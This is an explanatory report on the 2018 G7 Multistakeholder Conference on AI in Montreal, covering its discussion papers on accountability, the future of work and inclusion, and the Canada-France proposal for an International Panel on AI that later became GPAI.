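# The G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Montreal 2018, and the origins of the Global Partnership on AI

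## What had the G7 already agreed about AI before the conference?

Canada hosted the one-day G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal on 6 December 2018, on the topic "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". About 150 people from governments, companies, research institutions and civil society took part, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The conference is now notable mainly because Canada and France announced the mandate of a proposed International Panel on AI there. The panel began in altered form in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

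By the time of the conference, G7 ministers had been issuing statements that touched on AI for more than two years. The conference grew out of one of those statements.

### The G7 and its presidency

The Group of Seven consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It began in 1975 as a place for six governments to discuss inflation and recession, and Canada joined a year later. It has no charter or secretariat, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *What Does the G7 Do?*, so most of the work falls to the member holding the presidency, which rotates every year. Canada held it in 2018 and France in 2019. The host chooses the year's priorities and organises the leaders' summit and the related ministers' meetings. It therefore has a good deal of influence over what the seven governments discuss, but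 it can't control what the other six do afterwards.

G7 statements are not legally binding, but the German Federal Ministry of Health argues in *The Group of Seven* that they have considerable political effect because the members' combined weight leads other countries and international organisations to look to them. That effect depends on members standing by what they have agreed, which the United States did not do in June 2018. A few hours after Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that all seven leaders had joined the summit's closing communiqué, President Trump tweeted that he had told US officials not to endorse it. Lucey and Gillies (2018), in *Trump pulls out of joint G-7 statement, attacks Trudeau*, attributed the quarrel to tariffs and to Trudeau's remarks about them at a news conference.

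### Takamatsu and Torino

AI came onto the G7's agenda through ministers for information and communication technology (ICT), who met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016. It was their first such meeting in 20 years. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's communications minister, proposed that the group start work on international guidelines for AI research and development. Her ministry's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, contained eight principles:

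- transparency, meaning the ability to explain and verify how a system behaves
- assistance to users, including opportunities to make choices
- controllability by humans
- security
- safety for the lives and bodies of users and third parties
- privacy
- ethics, meaning respect for human dignity and autonomy in research
- accountability of researchers and developers to users and others with a stake

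The ministry took as its model the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

The other ministers probably agreed to little more than further discussion, though accounts differ. In *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), Yukiko Tsuchiya, a ministry official, wrote that the participating countries agreed to the proposal, which she described as one for a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". Takaichi claimed less at the time. The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules G-7 tech meeting* (2016) reported that she had found general support for further discussion. The G7's joint declaration (2016) does not include the eight principles and mentions AI only once, between 5G and robotics in a paragraph on emerging technologies. The ministry's own summary, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and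 Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), begins several entries with what the ministers "agreed", but begins the entry on AI with "Japan proposed".

G7 ICT and industry ministers met in Turin on 26 September 2017, under Italy's presidency. They gave AI its own heading in the G7's Torino declaration (2017) and endorsed a vision of "human-centric" AI that would drive innovation and growth, but they did not define the term. They came closest in the G7's annex on human-centric AI (2017), where they wrote of advancing the technology "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values", a phrase broad enough to fit almost any policy a G7 government might adopt.

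In the same annex, the ministers "acknowledge" the importance of researching AI's economic, ethical and legal issues, paying attention to discussions already under way, exploring multistakeholder approaches to regulation, and better understanding how to spread AI's benefits and train workers. None of these points required governments to take specific action. Meanwhile, a Japanese expert group had turned the Takamatsu principles into draft guidelines and added a ninth principle, on collaboration between systems. The Turin ministers cited that work as an example of useful exchange but did not adopt it. They looked forward to more dialogue, with support from the OECD.

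### The Innovation Ministers' Statement of March 2018

Canada brought AI into the G7's discussions through the topic of jobs. On 27 and 28 March 2018, the G7's employment and innovation ministers met in Montreal to discuss "Preparing for Jobs of the Future", an event separate from the December conference in the same city. Patty Hajdu, Canada's employment minister, and Navdeep Bains, its innovation minister, co-chaired the meeting, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Employment and Innovation Ministers prepare for jobs of the future* (2018). The innovation ministers issued a statement on AI, which is annexed to the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018).

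The ministers based their statement on three things they called "interconnected": economic growth, trust and adoption, and inclusion. Citing the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, they wrote that AI could add trillions of dollars a year to the world economy by as early as 2030. They called trust and adoption "necessary ingredients for economic growth", reasoning that the gains would come only if people and firms used the technology, and that people use what they trust. They valued inclusion partly for its own sake, so that everyone could benefit, and partly because they thought it "critical to ensuring broad public support for AI adoption".

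So the ministers treated trust mostly as a means to AI adoption. Their position is coherent, but they offered no evidence for the intermediate steps in their argument. The statement's two footnotes cite the PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast and a Canadian study of automation and the workforce.

For building trust, the ministers listed:

- education, and public awareness of AI's benefits
- more women in the workforce
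- safe and reliable applications on the market
- early thought about effects on citizens, including respect for privacy "as a fundamental value"
- mechanisms to make AI systems accountable
- industry-led processes for safety and vigilance in design
- efforts to prevent harmful misuse
- guidance, mainly from industry, on human intervention in automated decisions

They then named six things that G7 members "will endeavor to" do: fund research and entrepreneurship; study ethics and bias; raise public awareness; protect privacy and invest in cybersecurity; open up government data and support voluntary technical standards; and circulate the statement worldwide.

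"Human-centric" again has no definition. The ministers did not specify to whom an AI system's makers should be accountable, or how they would be held accountable. They wanted governments to remove "unjustifiable" regulatory barriers to applied AI but did not say how to judge which barriers are unjustifiable. They set no deadlines, funding amounts or measures of success for the six endeavours.

They promised to enforce "applicable" privacy legislation and to inform people about existing law, but did not commit to any new laws. The meeting took place during the scandal over a British firm that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Jean-Yves Duclos, another Canadian minister at the meeting, spoke to reporters about "loss of control and loss of ownership of personal data", as AFP reported in *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018).

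The ministers used their firmest wording on trade. They opposed unjustifiable data localisation rules (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country) and governments demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of market access. Both positions come almost word for word from the Takamatsu declaration, where they concerned the internet and software in general.

Before the meeting, ITI, a trade body for technology companies, published the industry's requests in *2018 G7 "Preparing for Jobs of the Future" Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018). It asked governments to coordinate investment in AI research and education, and cautioned the G7 against "getting ahead of domestic policymaking". It wanted any rules to address "actual harms", arguing that "speculative regulation can chill innovation".

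The ministers' text has much that industry would have liked: market-led innovation, voluntary standards, safety processes directed by industry, and no call for AI legislation. One difference from the industry request seems important. Regulating only actual harms means waiting for them to occur, whereas the ministers listed "early considerations to impacts on citizens" among the foundations of trust. It is hard to judge the companies' influence from the resemblance, since the Torino declaration had already included the language on voluntary, industry-led standards six months earlier.

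The ministers' most concrete decision was to convene a multistakeholder conference on AI, hosted by Canada, in the autumn of 2018. Canada would set up a time-limited working group to prepare the conference and advance the statement's aims in the meantime. Governments, academics, specialists and companies would meet at the conference to discuss economic, legal, social and ethical issues in the development and use of AI. The OECD would help to convene the wider dialogue. The March documents gave the conference no decision-making power, and the ministers did not mention a permanent body on AI.

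### The Charlevoix Common Vision

Canada and France reaffirmed the ministers' statement in the bilateral *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Two days later, on 9 June 2018, the G7 leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) at their summit in La Malbaie, in Quebec's Charlevoix region. Global Affairs Canada's catalogue record for the *Charlevoix common vision* (2018) describes it as one of eight declarations from that day. In his tweet, Trump mentioned only the communiqué, not the Common Vision.

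The Common Vision has twelve numbered commitments, which fall into six subjects:

| Subject | Commitments | What the leaders undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, security and trust | 1, 6, 10, 11 | Safeguard privacy; counter harmful stereotypes; foster safety and transparency; encourage voluntary codes on digital security |
| Research and business use | 2, 7 | Promote investment in AI that earns public trust; promote its use by small firms and firms outside the technology sector |
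| Skills and jobs | 3, 8 | Support lifelong learning and retraining, especially for women and people at risk of being left behind |
| Inclusion | 4, 9 | Involve women and marginalised people in developing AI; encourage investment that helps unpaid caregivers |
| Dialogue | 5 | Facilitate multistakeholder discussion to inform policy |
| Trade | 12 | Support open markets and the free flow of information; protect intellectual property |

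Most of the commitments are weakly worded. Four begin with "support", three with "promote" and two with "encourage". In the first, the leaders commit to "endeavour to promote" human-centric AI. Only the eleventh begins with "ensure", and it commits them to ensuring that AI respects "applicable frameworks" for privacy and data protection, meaning the rules that already apply.

In *G7 AI Governance* (2025), John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts differently, splitting compound sentences into separate promises. He finds 24 AI commitments from the Charlevoix summit, 23 of them in the Common Vision. G7 leaders had made none before. He classes 21 of the 24 as dealing with AI's risks and eight as promoting gender equality.

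Kirton contrasts this with the G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity (2025), from the next summit Canada hosted, at Kananaskis, Alberta. The leaders still wrote of a "human-centric approach", but of the 47 commitments he finds in the statement, eight recognise any risk and one concerns gender. He concludes that the leaders at Kananaskis deliberately moved the emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards.

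The direction of that shift is easy to believe, but its size is less certain. Kirton identifies each risk-related commitment for 2025 but gives only a total for 2018, so readers can't check his count of 21. That count implies that only three Charlevoix commitments were not about risk, yet more than three seem to fit that description, including promoting AI in small companies, exchanging information on workforce training, and encouraging investment for the benefit of caregivers. He seems to be using a broad sense of "risk" for the earlier summit.

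Kirton also reports that members' compliance with their AI commitments has averaged 92%, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. The 92% average is based on four assessed commitments across four summits. The one from Charlevoix, on workforce development and retraining, scored 75%.

The leaders' text contains less reasoning than the ministers' statement and more on gender and work, but much of it is taken from that statement. The first commitment repeats the ministers' paragraph on privacy and cybersecurity nearly word for word, with two small insertions. After "safeguarding privacy", the leaders added "including through the development of appropriate legal regimes", which allows for the possibility of new law. They also changed "enforcement" of privacy legislation to "appropriate enforcement", which softens the commitment.

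The leaders' language on trade was blunter than the ministers'. The ministers had recognised that governments have a legitimate interest in assessing software security, but the leaders dropped that qualification and listed source code disclosure among "discriminatory trade practices". They also left out the ministers' call to remove regulatory barriers to applied AI and asked instead for a "predictable and stable policy environment".

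The Common Vision does not mention the autumn conference, the working group or the OECD. The leaders made only a general commitment to "facilitate multistakeholder dialogue", so the mandate for the conference, held in December, came from the innovation ministers' decision in March.

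## Who took part in the Montreal conference, and what did they discuss?

Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, hosted the conference, which he and his G7 counterparts had agreed on in March. It was one of the last events of Canada's G7 presidency, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada to host landmark G7 conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Many leading researchers were probably already in Montreal that week for the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then called NIPS, now NeurIPS), the largest research meeting in machine learning. It ran from 3 to 8 December at the Palais des congrès, according to Digital Journal's *Canada to host G7 conference on AI in Montreal December 6*.

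### The day at Element AI

The participants met at the offices of Element AI, a Montreal AI company, for a day of expert talks, panels and breakout sessions. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Bains to attend G7 Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Bains would join a 12:15 panel called "Where does AI go from here? Envisioning a future with AI" and give closing remarks at 4:15. The department planned to webcast both but closed the breakout and plenary sessions to the media.

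The G7 partners selected the participants. Besides Bains, the politicians present included Justin Trudeau; Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs; and Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's economy minister, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Trudeau greeted Jean-François Gagné of Element AI from the stage. Ian Kerr, a University of Ottawa professor who advised the American privacy group EPIC, presented a paper on accountability, according to EPIC's *Ian Kerr Presents at G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, spoke on a panel.

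Other names come from notices published before the event, which show who planned to attend but not who did. The APEC Digital Hub for Mental Health (2018) announced an afternoon panel called "From Research to Commercialization". James Kurose of the US National Science Foundation was to moderate it, and the speakers were:

- Lucilla Sioli, the European Commission's director for AI and digital industry
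- Genevieve Tanguay, a vice-president of Canada's National Research Council
- Michael Zeller, head of AI strategy at the company Software AG
- Andy Greenshaw, the Hub's own scientific director

Two days before the conference, Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, wrote in *Debating the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) that he had been invited as a US expert.

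Trudeau used the conference to announce that the federal government would invest up to nearly C$230 million in SCALE.AI, a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies that applies AI to supply chains. Private partners would match the federal money dollar for dollar, and Quebec added C$60 million. The government had already chosen SCALE.AI for funding in February (SCALE AI, 2018), so only the signed agreement was new in December. Trudeau expected it to create more than 16,000 jobs and add more than C$16 billion to the economy over ten years, but did not explain the basis for either figure.

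Most of Trudeau's speech was about this investment in AI and Canada's competitiveness, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's transcript, *PM Trudeau announces investment in AI to create over 16,000 jobs*. Near the end, he said that AI was taking the world into "uncharted territory" and turned to the expert panel that Canada and France were setting up.

### Four themes, and a thin record

The conference had four themes: AI for Society, Unleashing Innovation, Accountability in AI, and the Future of Work. Each G7 country took charge of one theme, prepared a discussion paper on it and led a breakout session with the participants. The clearest account of how the discussions worked is in *国際的な議論の動向* ("Trends in international discussion"), a 2018 briefing by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

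The ministry names the lead countries for only one theme, accountability, which Canada and Japan shared. The paper on work came from Italian and French institutions, which suggests that Italy and France led that session. If no country led more than one theme, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States presumably divided the remaining two.

The papers' proposals are much easier to find than participants' reactions to them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists an agenda and a Final Summary Report on its conference page, but neither seems to be readily available now. The main surviving record of the discussion is a single paragraph in the Japanese briefing, and it covers only the accountability session.

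### Accountability in AI

Canada's government asked for the accountability paper, and six authors from Canada and Japan wrote it. Three of them chaired the breakout session: Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo for Japan, and Kerr and Jason Millar, both of the University of Ottawa, for Canada. The paper does not state a government position. *Responsabilité en matière d'IA* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), the French version, carries a notice that it is a draft for discussion and does not represent the views of the G7.

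Millar, Barron and colleagues (2018), in *Accountability in AI*, describe accountability as "answerability" for actions, decisions, products and policies. They find three senses of the word in writing about AI:

- **A feature of the AI system itself.** Developers could partly achieve this by making the system able to explain its outputs.
- **A matter of who answers for the effects.** Here the task is to work out which people or groups are responsible for what an algorithm does.
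- **A feature of the whole "sociotechnical system".** This takes in the organisations and procedures that develop, buy, deploy and use the AI, as well as the software.

Millar and colleagues give the example of a routine update to a program that routes automated vehicles, which could quickly shift risk among millions of people. Engineers might be able to explain the new routes, and a court might be able to identify the company responsible, even if nobody had been required to study the update's effects before its release. An algorithmic impact assessment, which the research institute AI Now had proposed on the model of privacy impact assessments, would address that gap. Millar and colleagues don't work through the example in this way, but they doubt that existing regimes such as tort law and consumer protection could cope with it.

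Millar and colleagues lean towards the broadest meaning of "accountability". The World Wide Web Foundation had distinguished "algorithmic accountability", the duty of designers to provide evidence of harms, from "algorithmic justice", the ability to provide redress. It worried that focusing on redress would distract designers from anticipating harm before release. Millar and colleagues accept this but add that too much emphasis on designers could distract from everyone else involved. They also argue that transparency alone does not produce accountability, because someone still needs a process for acting on what it reveals.

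The most useful part of the paper is probably its treatment of trust. In March the innovation ministers had treated trust mainly as something to build so that people would adopt AI. Millar and colleagues consider that goal incomplete, because people can trust a system too much as well as too little. They define trustworthiness as the extent to which a system reliably fulfils its designated purpose, and appropriate trust as trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. They illustrate over-trust with accidents in which drivers wrongly believed that an automated vehicle could handle the driving. Their example of appropriate trust is air travel, which people trust a great deal and with good reason. If they are right, a campaign that raised public confidence in AI without improving the systems could do harm.

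Their definition would count a system as trustworthy even if it reliably fulfilled a harmful purpose, such as unlawful surveillance. The authors' wider concern with affected people and the surrounding institutions partly addresses this problem, but the definition itself does not.

They put seven questions to the conference, which in shortened form are:

1. What principles of AI accountability could all sectors share?
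2. How can we tell which AI systems need stricter accountability?
3. How can accountability regimes promote trustworthy AI that people trust to the right degree?
4. How do we balance accountability with innovation?
5. How can a diverse and representative range of people help to develop these regimes?
6. Which uses of algorithmic decision-making call for regulation, and which for other mechanisms?
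7. What roles should governments, companies, courts and others play, and how should they coordinate across borders?

#### What the consultation found

The authors had put an early draft online, and people in Canada and Japan commented on it. They disagreed about the sixth question. One comment was that codes of conduct would not be enough to "constrain abuse" and that "legal responses will be required". Another was that AI was at an early stage and that its principles should be "non-regulatory" so as not to hamper innovation. A third was that voluntary guidelines can in time become "de facto hard law", because people come to see them as the minimum a firm must do to avoid negligence, which makes the disagreement look less absolute.

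The summary condenses and rewords the comments without reporting who made each one or how many people agreed with it. Readers can therefore tell that there was disagreement, but not which side was larger.

Thierer had made a fuller case against new regulation before he travelled to Montreal. He favoured "soft law", meaning best practices, codes of conduct and multistakeholder processes, over what he called preemptive, top-down controls on technologies that are hard to predict. He also opposed a new regulator for AI and robotics, arguing that existing American agencies already covered driverless cars, drones and AI-based medical devices, and that established companies could use a new agency to keep competitors out. The last argument has force, but one respondent to the consultation wrote that even if the free market eventually produced accountable AI, the harms along the way could be serious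 enough to justify government involvement.

Other respondents suggested mechanisms such as independent compliance audits, a review body for some AI applications modelled on research ethics boards or clinical trials, insurance, and a way to stop an AI system immediately once it causes damage. Respondents also asked, in separate comments, for "close attention to scenarios in which human control of AI systems can be lost" and for attention to future AI as well as current problems. The authors reported both comments, but none of their seven questions covers loss of control.

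They ended with five things the G7 could do:

- explore opening the "emerging Canada-France international study group on AI" to other G7 members
- endorse an existing set of principles on ethical AI, or write a new one
- form a working group to share good practice
- hold a regular multistakeholder summit
- support national work on accountability

Canada and France either took up the first idea or had already thought of it, since Trudeau invited the other G7 members to join on the day of the conference.

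#### What participants said

The Japanese ministry lists five opinions from the breakout session. Participants said that:

- society needs systems that turn accountability into trust
- someone has to bridge the gap between abstract principles and concrete measures
- policymakers must weigh trade-offs involving privacy, fairness and other values
- accountability for an AI system's processes and accountability for its results both deserve attention
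- too much trust and too little trust are both undesirable

The co-chairs reported back to the plenary. The last opinion comes straight from the discussion paper, so participants seem to have taken up at least one of its main arguments. The point about principles and concrete measures goes further, since several sets of AI principles already existed by the end of 2018. But the ministry presents these as the views of unnamed speakers, not as agreed conclusions. Its list does not mention binding law or loss of human control, though the summary is too short to show that nobody raised them.

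### The Future of Work

In *The Future of Work*, Metta, Maresca and colleagues (2018) ask whether AI will replace human work (substitution) or make it more productive (complementarity). They try to answer by looking at tasks, since most jobs consist of several and AI affects each differently.

AI can do some tasks that had been too slow or too expensive for people to do, such as continuous health monitoring, and in these cases it replaces nobody. It can also take over tasks that people already perform, such as motorway driving for road freight, and workers may move into supervising the machines. In other cases, such as medical diagnosis, AI can assist with a decision that a person still makes.

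The distinction becomes difficult to draw for this last group. The paper gives two reasons why a human stays involved, which are that the technology isn't good enough yet, or that patients, customers or the law won't accept a machine deciding alone. The first reason weakens as the technology improves, so a job can look complementary to AI for some years and then turn out to be replaceable. The paper acknowledges this possibility in its discussion of lorry drivers. If driverless lorries spread gradually, retirement and retraining may be enough to manage the change. If a safe, legal and affordable driverless lorry arrived suddenly, many drivers would need new occupations quickly.

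They also don't assume that workers who keep their jobs will be better off. When AI answers a customer service department's simple queries, the staff are left with the difficult ones, which require more skill but may exhaust them. Systems that pass instructions to workers can isolate them and reduce their autonomy.

Metta and colleagues take their figures from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, which studied 820 occupational roles. It estimated that machines could fully automate fewer than 5% of jobs, but could automate 30% of the tasks in about 60% of jobs. These estimates describe what is technically possible. Metta and colleagues point out that actual adoption also depends on costs, labour markets, regulation and public acceptance. They also cite a McKinsey figure of $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion for the value of deep learning in data analysis, but do not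 give the period it covers.

Their recommendations fall under three headings:

- **Education and training.** They want programmes for four groups: AI scientists, experts in the fields where people apply AI, teachers, and the general public. Workers should be able to add short certified "skills blocks" to their qualifications without starting a whole new course.
- **Research and innovation.** Governments should fund basic and applied research, help small firms, and create open data sets that respect privacy and copyright. The authors also propose joint international research centres.
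- **Wider access to AI.** Public institutions should promote open platforms where people can find software, data and computing resources for a particular field.

These proposals would help people adapt, but they offer little to workers who can't retrain in time. The authors were optimistic and wrote that they would "bet" against AI causing work to disappear, a scenario they called more fiction than science. They thought this partly because of how they saw the technology, since AI in 2018 still needed large amounts of human-labelled data and a fresh effort for each new problem. They listed artificial general intelligence as "still far away" and added that it might not be essential.

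Those views date from 2018, and the one about general AI now looks much less secure. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). However, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) did not expect AI to outperform top professionals across mainly non-physical occupations until 2050. The view on employment has held up better so far, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

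### AI for Society and Unleashing Innovation

The paper on inclusion, *AI for Society* (2018), starts from the worry that AI will amplify existing prejudice or leave vulnerable people out. Its summary covers two problems that call for different remedies. The first is bias or exclusion in the systems themselves, and the paper suggests involving end users in design and setting up adequate governance to address it. The second is that even a well-designed system may benefit only some people. For example, only rich countries or hospitals might have the latest tools for detecting disease early, and automation might put people out of work.

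For the second problem, the inclusion paper proposes applications for excluded groups, better access to training, data and venture capital, and higher numeracy and digital literacy. It also asks countries to consider retraining schemes, updated labour policies and a broader social safety net, which Metta and colleagues, who concentrated on skills, did not propose. More hopefully, it argues that AI can reveal biases in existing systems and processes.

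The paper raised three questions: how to build gender, social and cultural diversity into AI design; how countries can learn from one another about inclusion; and what government, universities and industry can do to promote inclusive use. These are broad enough that almost any participant could have agreed with their aims. None addresses the harder issue of who would pay for the safety net or the wider access.

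The discussion paper for the Unleashing Innovation theme does not appear to be publicly available. The panel on "From Research to Commercialization" seems close to that theme, although the APEC Digital Hub for Mental Health did not link the two in its notice. The Hub said only that the panellists would discuss challenges in research and development, deployment and commercialisation. Greenshaw argued in the same notice that Canada could gain economically if private companies and health providers worked with the country's academic AI and health experts.

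## What were Canada and France proposing in the International Panel on AI?

Canada and France first proposed the panel on 7 June 2018, shortly before the Charlevoix summit. They called it an "international study group" and wanted it to become a global reference point for research results and good practice in AI. They reasoned that AI would soon influence all human activity and that governments therefore needed a way to anticipate its effects and coordinate their responses.

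According to the text published by Global Affairs Canada, the group would consist of government experts and internationally recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a "small permanent structure". Navdeep Bains signed the statement for Canada and Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, signed for France. The two countries also promised a task force to advise on the group's scope, governance and implementation. The task force was due to report by the end of the year, and they would share the results within the G7.

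### The mandate announced in December

Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi announced plans for the panel, which now had a name and a proposed mandate, at the December conference, according to *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018). *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) names Bains as a third announcer and describes the event as a first step towards establishing the panel.

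The panel's mission would be to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". Canada and France wanted this AI to be human-centric, respect human rights and diversity, include more people, and serve innovation and growth. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments and set up working groups, partly to share information. It would also follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, look for gaps and help to coordinate.

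The panel would aim to consider AI from six perspectives:

- progress in science and technology
- changes in the economy
- human rights
- society and "the collective"
- "geopolitical developments"
- cultural diversity

Canada and France also listed eight possible themes as examples. Two are about data (collection and access; control and privacy) and two are about public attitudes (trust; acceptance and adoption). The others are the future of work; governance, laws and justice; responsible AI and human rights; and equity, responsibility and public good. None explicitly covers safety, military use or loss of human control, though a panel that took "geopolitical developments" seriously would have found it hard to ignore military AI.

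All of this concerns what the panel would study. The task force was also supposed to advise on governance and implementation, but the mandate contains almost nothing on either. It does not specify which countries could join, who would pay, who would choose the experts or who would approve the reports.

Mahjoubi gave reporters a partial answer about who would join the panel. According to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel*, he expected both G7 and EU countries to take part. McIntyre reports only that some G7 and EU members had shown interest. Both outlets relied on the same MIT Technology Review article, so they don't corroborate each other, and McIntyre's more cautious version seems safer.

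An undated draft fact sheet from the French government, the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle* (the panel's French name), goes further. It proposes that the participating countries govern the panel. An annual high-level meeting would set its strategic direction. A steering committee with members from governments, companies, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year. A plenary of experts from these sectors would carry out the work and meet once a year to produce a report. The panel would also have a secretariat and a declaration of shared values that participants would commit to respecting. Even this draft has no budget or procedure for choosing experts.

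### Who would set the agenda?

In June, Canada and France wrote that the group "must be able to work independently" in analysing scientific, technical and socioeconomic information. CIFAR's *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018) welcomed it as an "independent expert group". CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, was not a neutral observer, since it manages the federal government's C$125 million AI strategy, but its description suggests that sympathetic experts accepted the promise of independence without question.

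The December mandate has no such promise. Instead, the panel would produce reports "at the request of its members".

The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because a body can take its questions from governments and still reach its own conclusions. National academies of science often work this way when a ministry commissions a study but can't edit the findings. The June wording was about the panel's analysis, and nothing in the December mandate would have let members alter it.

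Still, whoever picks the questions has a lot of power. Suppose several member governments were using facial recognition in policing. They could request reports on AI in medicine and farming but never on policing. The panel would then have nothing to say on a subject that mattered to the public, even though nobody had interfered with its findings. The mandate allows the panel to "identify gaps", but it doesn't clearly allow the panel to start its own report to fill one.

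How much this would have mattered depends on how many members it would take to make a request and who could be a member, neither of which Canada and France specified. If one member was enough, the panel would miss only the topics that no member wanted to raise, but if all had to agree, any member could block a topic. If research institutions could join, experts could put forward their own questions, and if companies could join, firms with products to sell could do the same.

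The panel's purpose also changed between June and December, which may matter as much as the wording on independence. The June statement aimed to promote AI's development, but it gave the study group the job of understanding AI technologies and identifying "the consequences of their use". By December the mission was to support and guide adoption. A panel with that mission assumes that countries should adopt AI and considers how to do it responsibly, so it would be awkward for it to conclude that some uses are not worth having. The French draft is more openly promotional. It has the panel highlight AI's main successes and does not mention failures.

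### The IPCC as a model

The comparison with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) came from Emmanuel Macron, France's president, and appears in neither the June statement nor the December mandate. On 12 November 2018, he told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Paris that he would use France's G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC". He wanted the OECD to support its work on innovation and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to support its work on ethics (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). He also planned to bring AI specialists together in mid-2019 to lay the basis for the network. His government knew the IPCC at first hand, as Vidal had spoken at the opening of its 30th-anniversary plenary that March (Vidal, 2018, *Ouverture de la 47ème assemblée plénière du GIEC*).

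The IPCC, which two UN bodies set up in 1988, does no research of its own. A report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Member governments agree on the report's outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership selects them.
3. The authors, who are unpaid, assess the published research and state how confident they are in their main findings.
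4. Outside experts and governments comment on successive drafts.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

In the last step, delegates can change the wording, but the result must stay consistent with the long underlying report, which governments accept as a whole rather than edit line by line.

So governments are involved at the start and end of the IPCC's work, and the authors control what happens in between. A panel that reports at its members' request is therefore closer to the IPCC than it first looks. But by December, Canada and France had not supplied the other half of the model, the rules on selection, review and consistency with the evidence that protect the authors.

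Like the IPCC, the planned panel would have gathered research from many disciplines for governments to use. The IPCC tries to inform policy without recommending particular policies, whereas the AI panel would "guide AI policy development", collect best practices and convene other initiatives. It would also have given companies and civil society a formal role alongside governments.

Any UN member state can join the IPCC, while the AI panel would probably have begun with G7 and EU countries willing to accept a declaration of values. *Making Sense of AI* (2019), a paper from the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, considered the IPCC as a model for AI because it might help fill gaps in global governance, including gaps in forecasting technical progress and in global participation. A panel of mostly wealthy democracies could have worked on forecasting, but it would have done little for participation.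 Two weeks after the Montreal conference, Miailhe's *AI & Global Governance* (2018) argued for an *intergovernmental* panel, whereas Canada and France had chosen the looser word "international".

#### Where AI is unlike the climate

Even a faithful copy of the IPCC would have had trouble with AI, first of all because AI changes so quickly. IPCC assessment cycles take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A cycle of that length starting in December 2018 would have ended in 2024 or 2025, at least two years after the release of ChatGPT. The long cycle does leave time for extensive review. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025, has to report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between, but those briefs get less scientific scrutiny. Producing reports on request might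 have suited AI better than a fixed cycle, provided someone asked for them in time.

Access to evidence is probably the harder problem. Climate scientists rely heavily on public weather stations, satellites and ocean measurements, but much of the evidence about how AI systems work, who uses them and what goes wrong belongs to the companies that build them. Benkler (2019), in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, argued that companies had gained the power to frame research on how their systems affect society, and that governments should insist that they share enough data for others to hold them to account. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, who later proposed a global AI observatory modelled on the IPCC, noted the paradox that so little is known about a field founded on data.

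An IPCC-style panel that assesses only published research would have the same problem, because it would depend on what companies chose to publish. Including industry might have improved access to their data, but it would also have given companies a say in how the panel interpreted the evidence. The mandate lists data access as a possible theme but gives the panel no power to obtain data.

Finally, there is no agreed measure of AI's harm. Climate researchers can compare scenarios by the rise in average global temperature and trace that rise to tonnes of greenhouse gas. There is no common unit for a biased hiring system, a lost job and a breach of privacy, and people disagree about whether some of these are harms at all. The IPCC also deals with losses that are hard to quantify, such as the disappearance of species, but it can at least tie them to a level of warming. An AI panel would have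 had to argue about values much earlier in its work. That is a good reason to include ethics, as Macron insisted, but also a reason to expect governments to interfere.

### The dispute over independence

*International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), an August editorial in *Nature*, asked that the group be supported and shielded from undue influence. These aims are in tension, because governments and companies are the most likely to provide money, staff and data, and also the most likely to want a say in the results. Benkler had warned of the danger from companies in the same journal three months earlier. The December mandate did least to guard against influence from governments, since it set no rules on money, appointments or approval.

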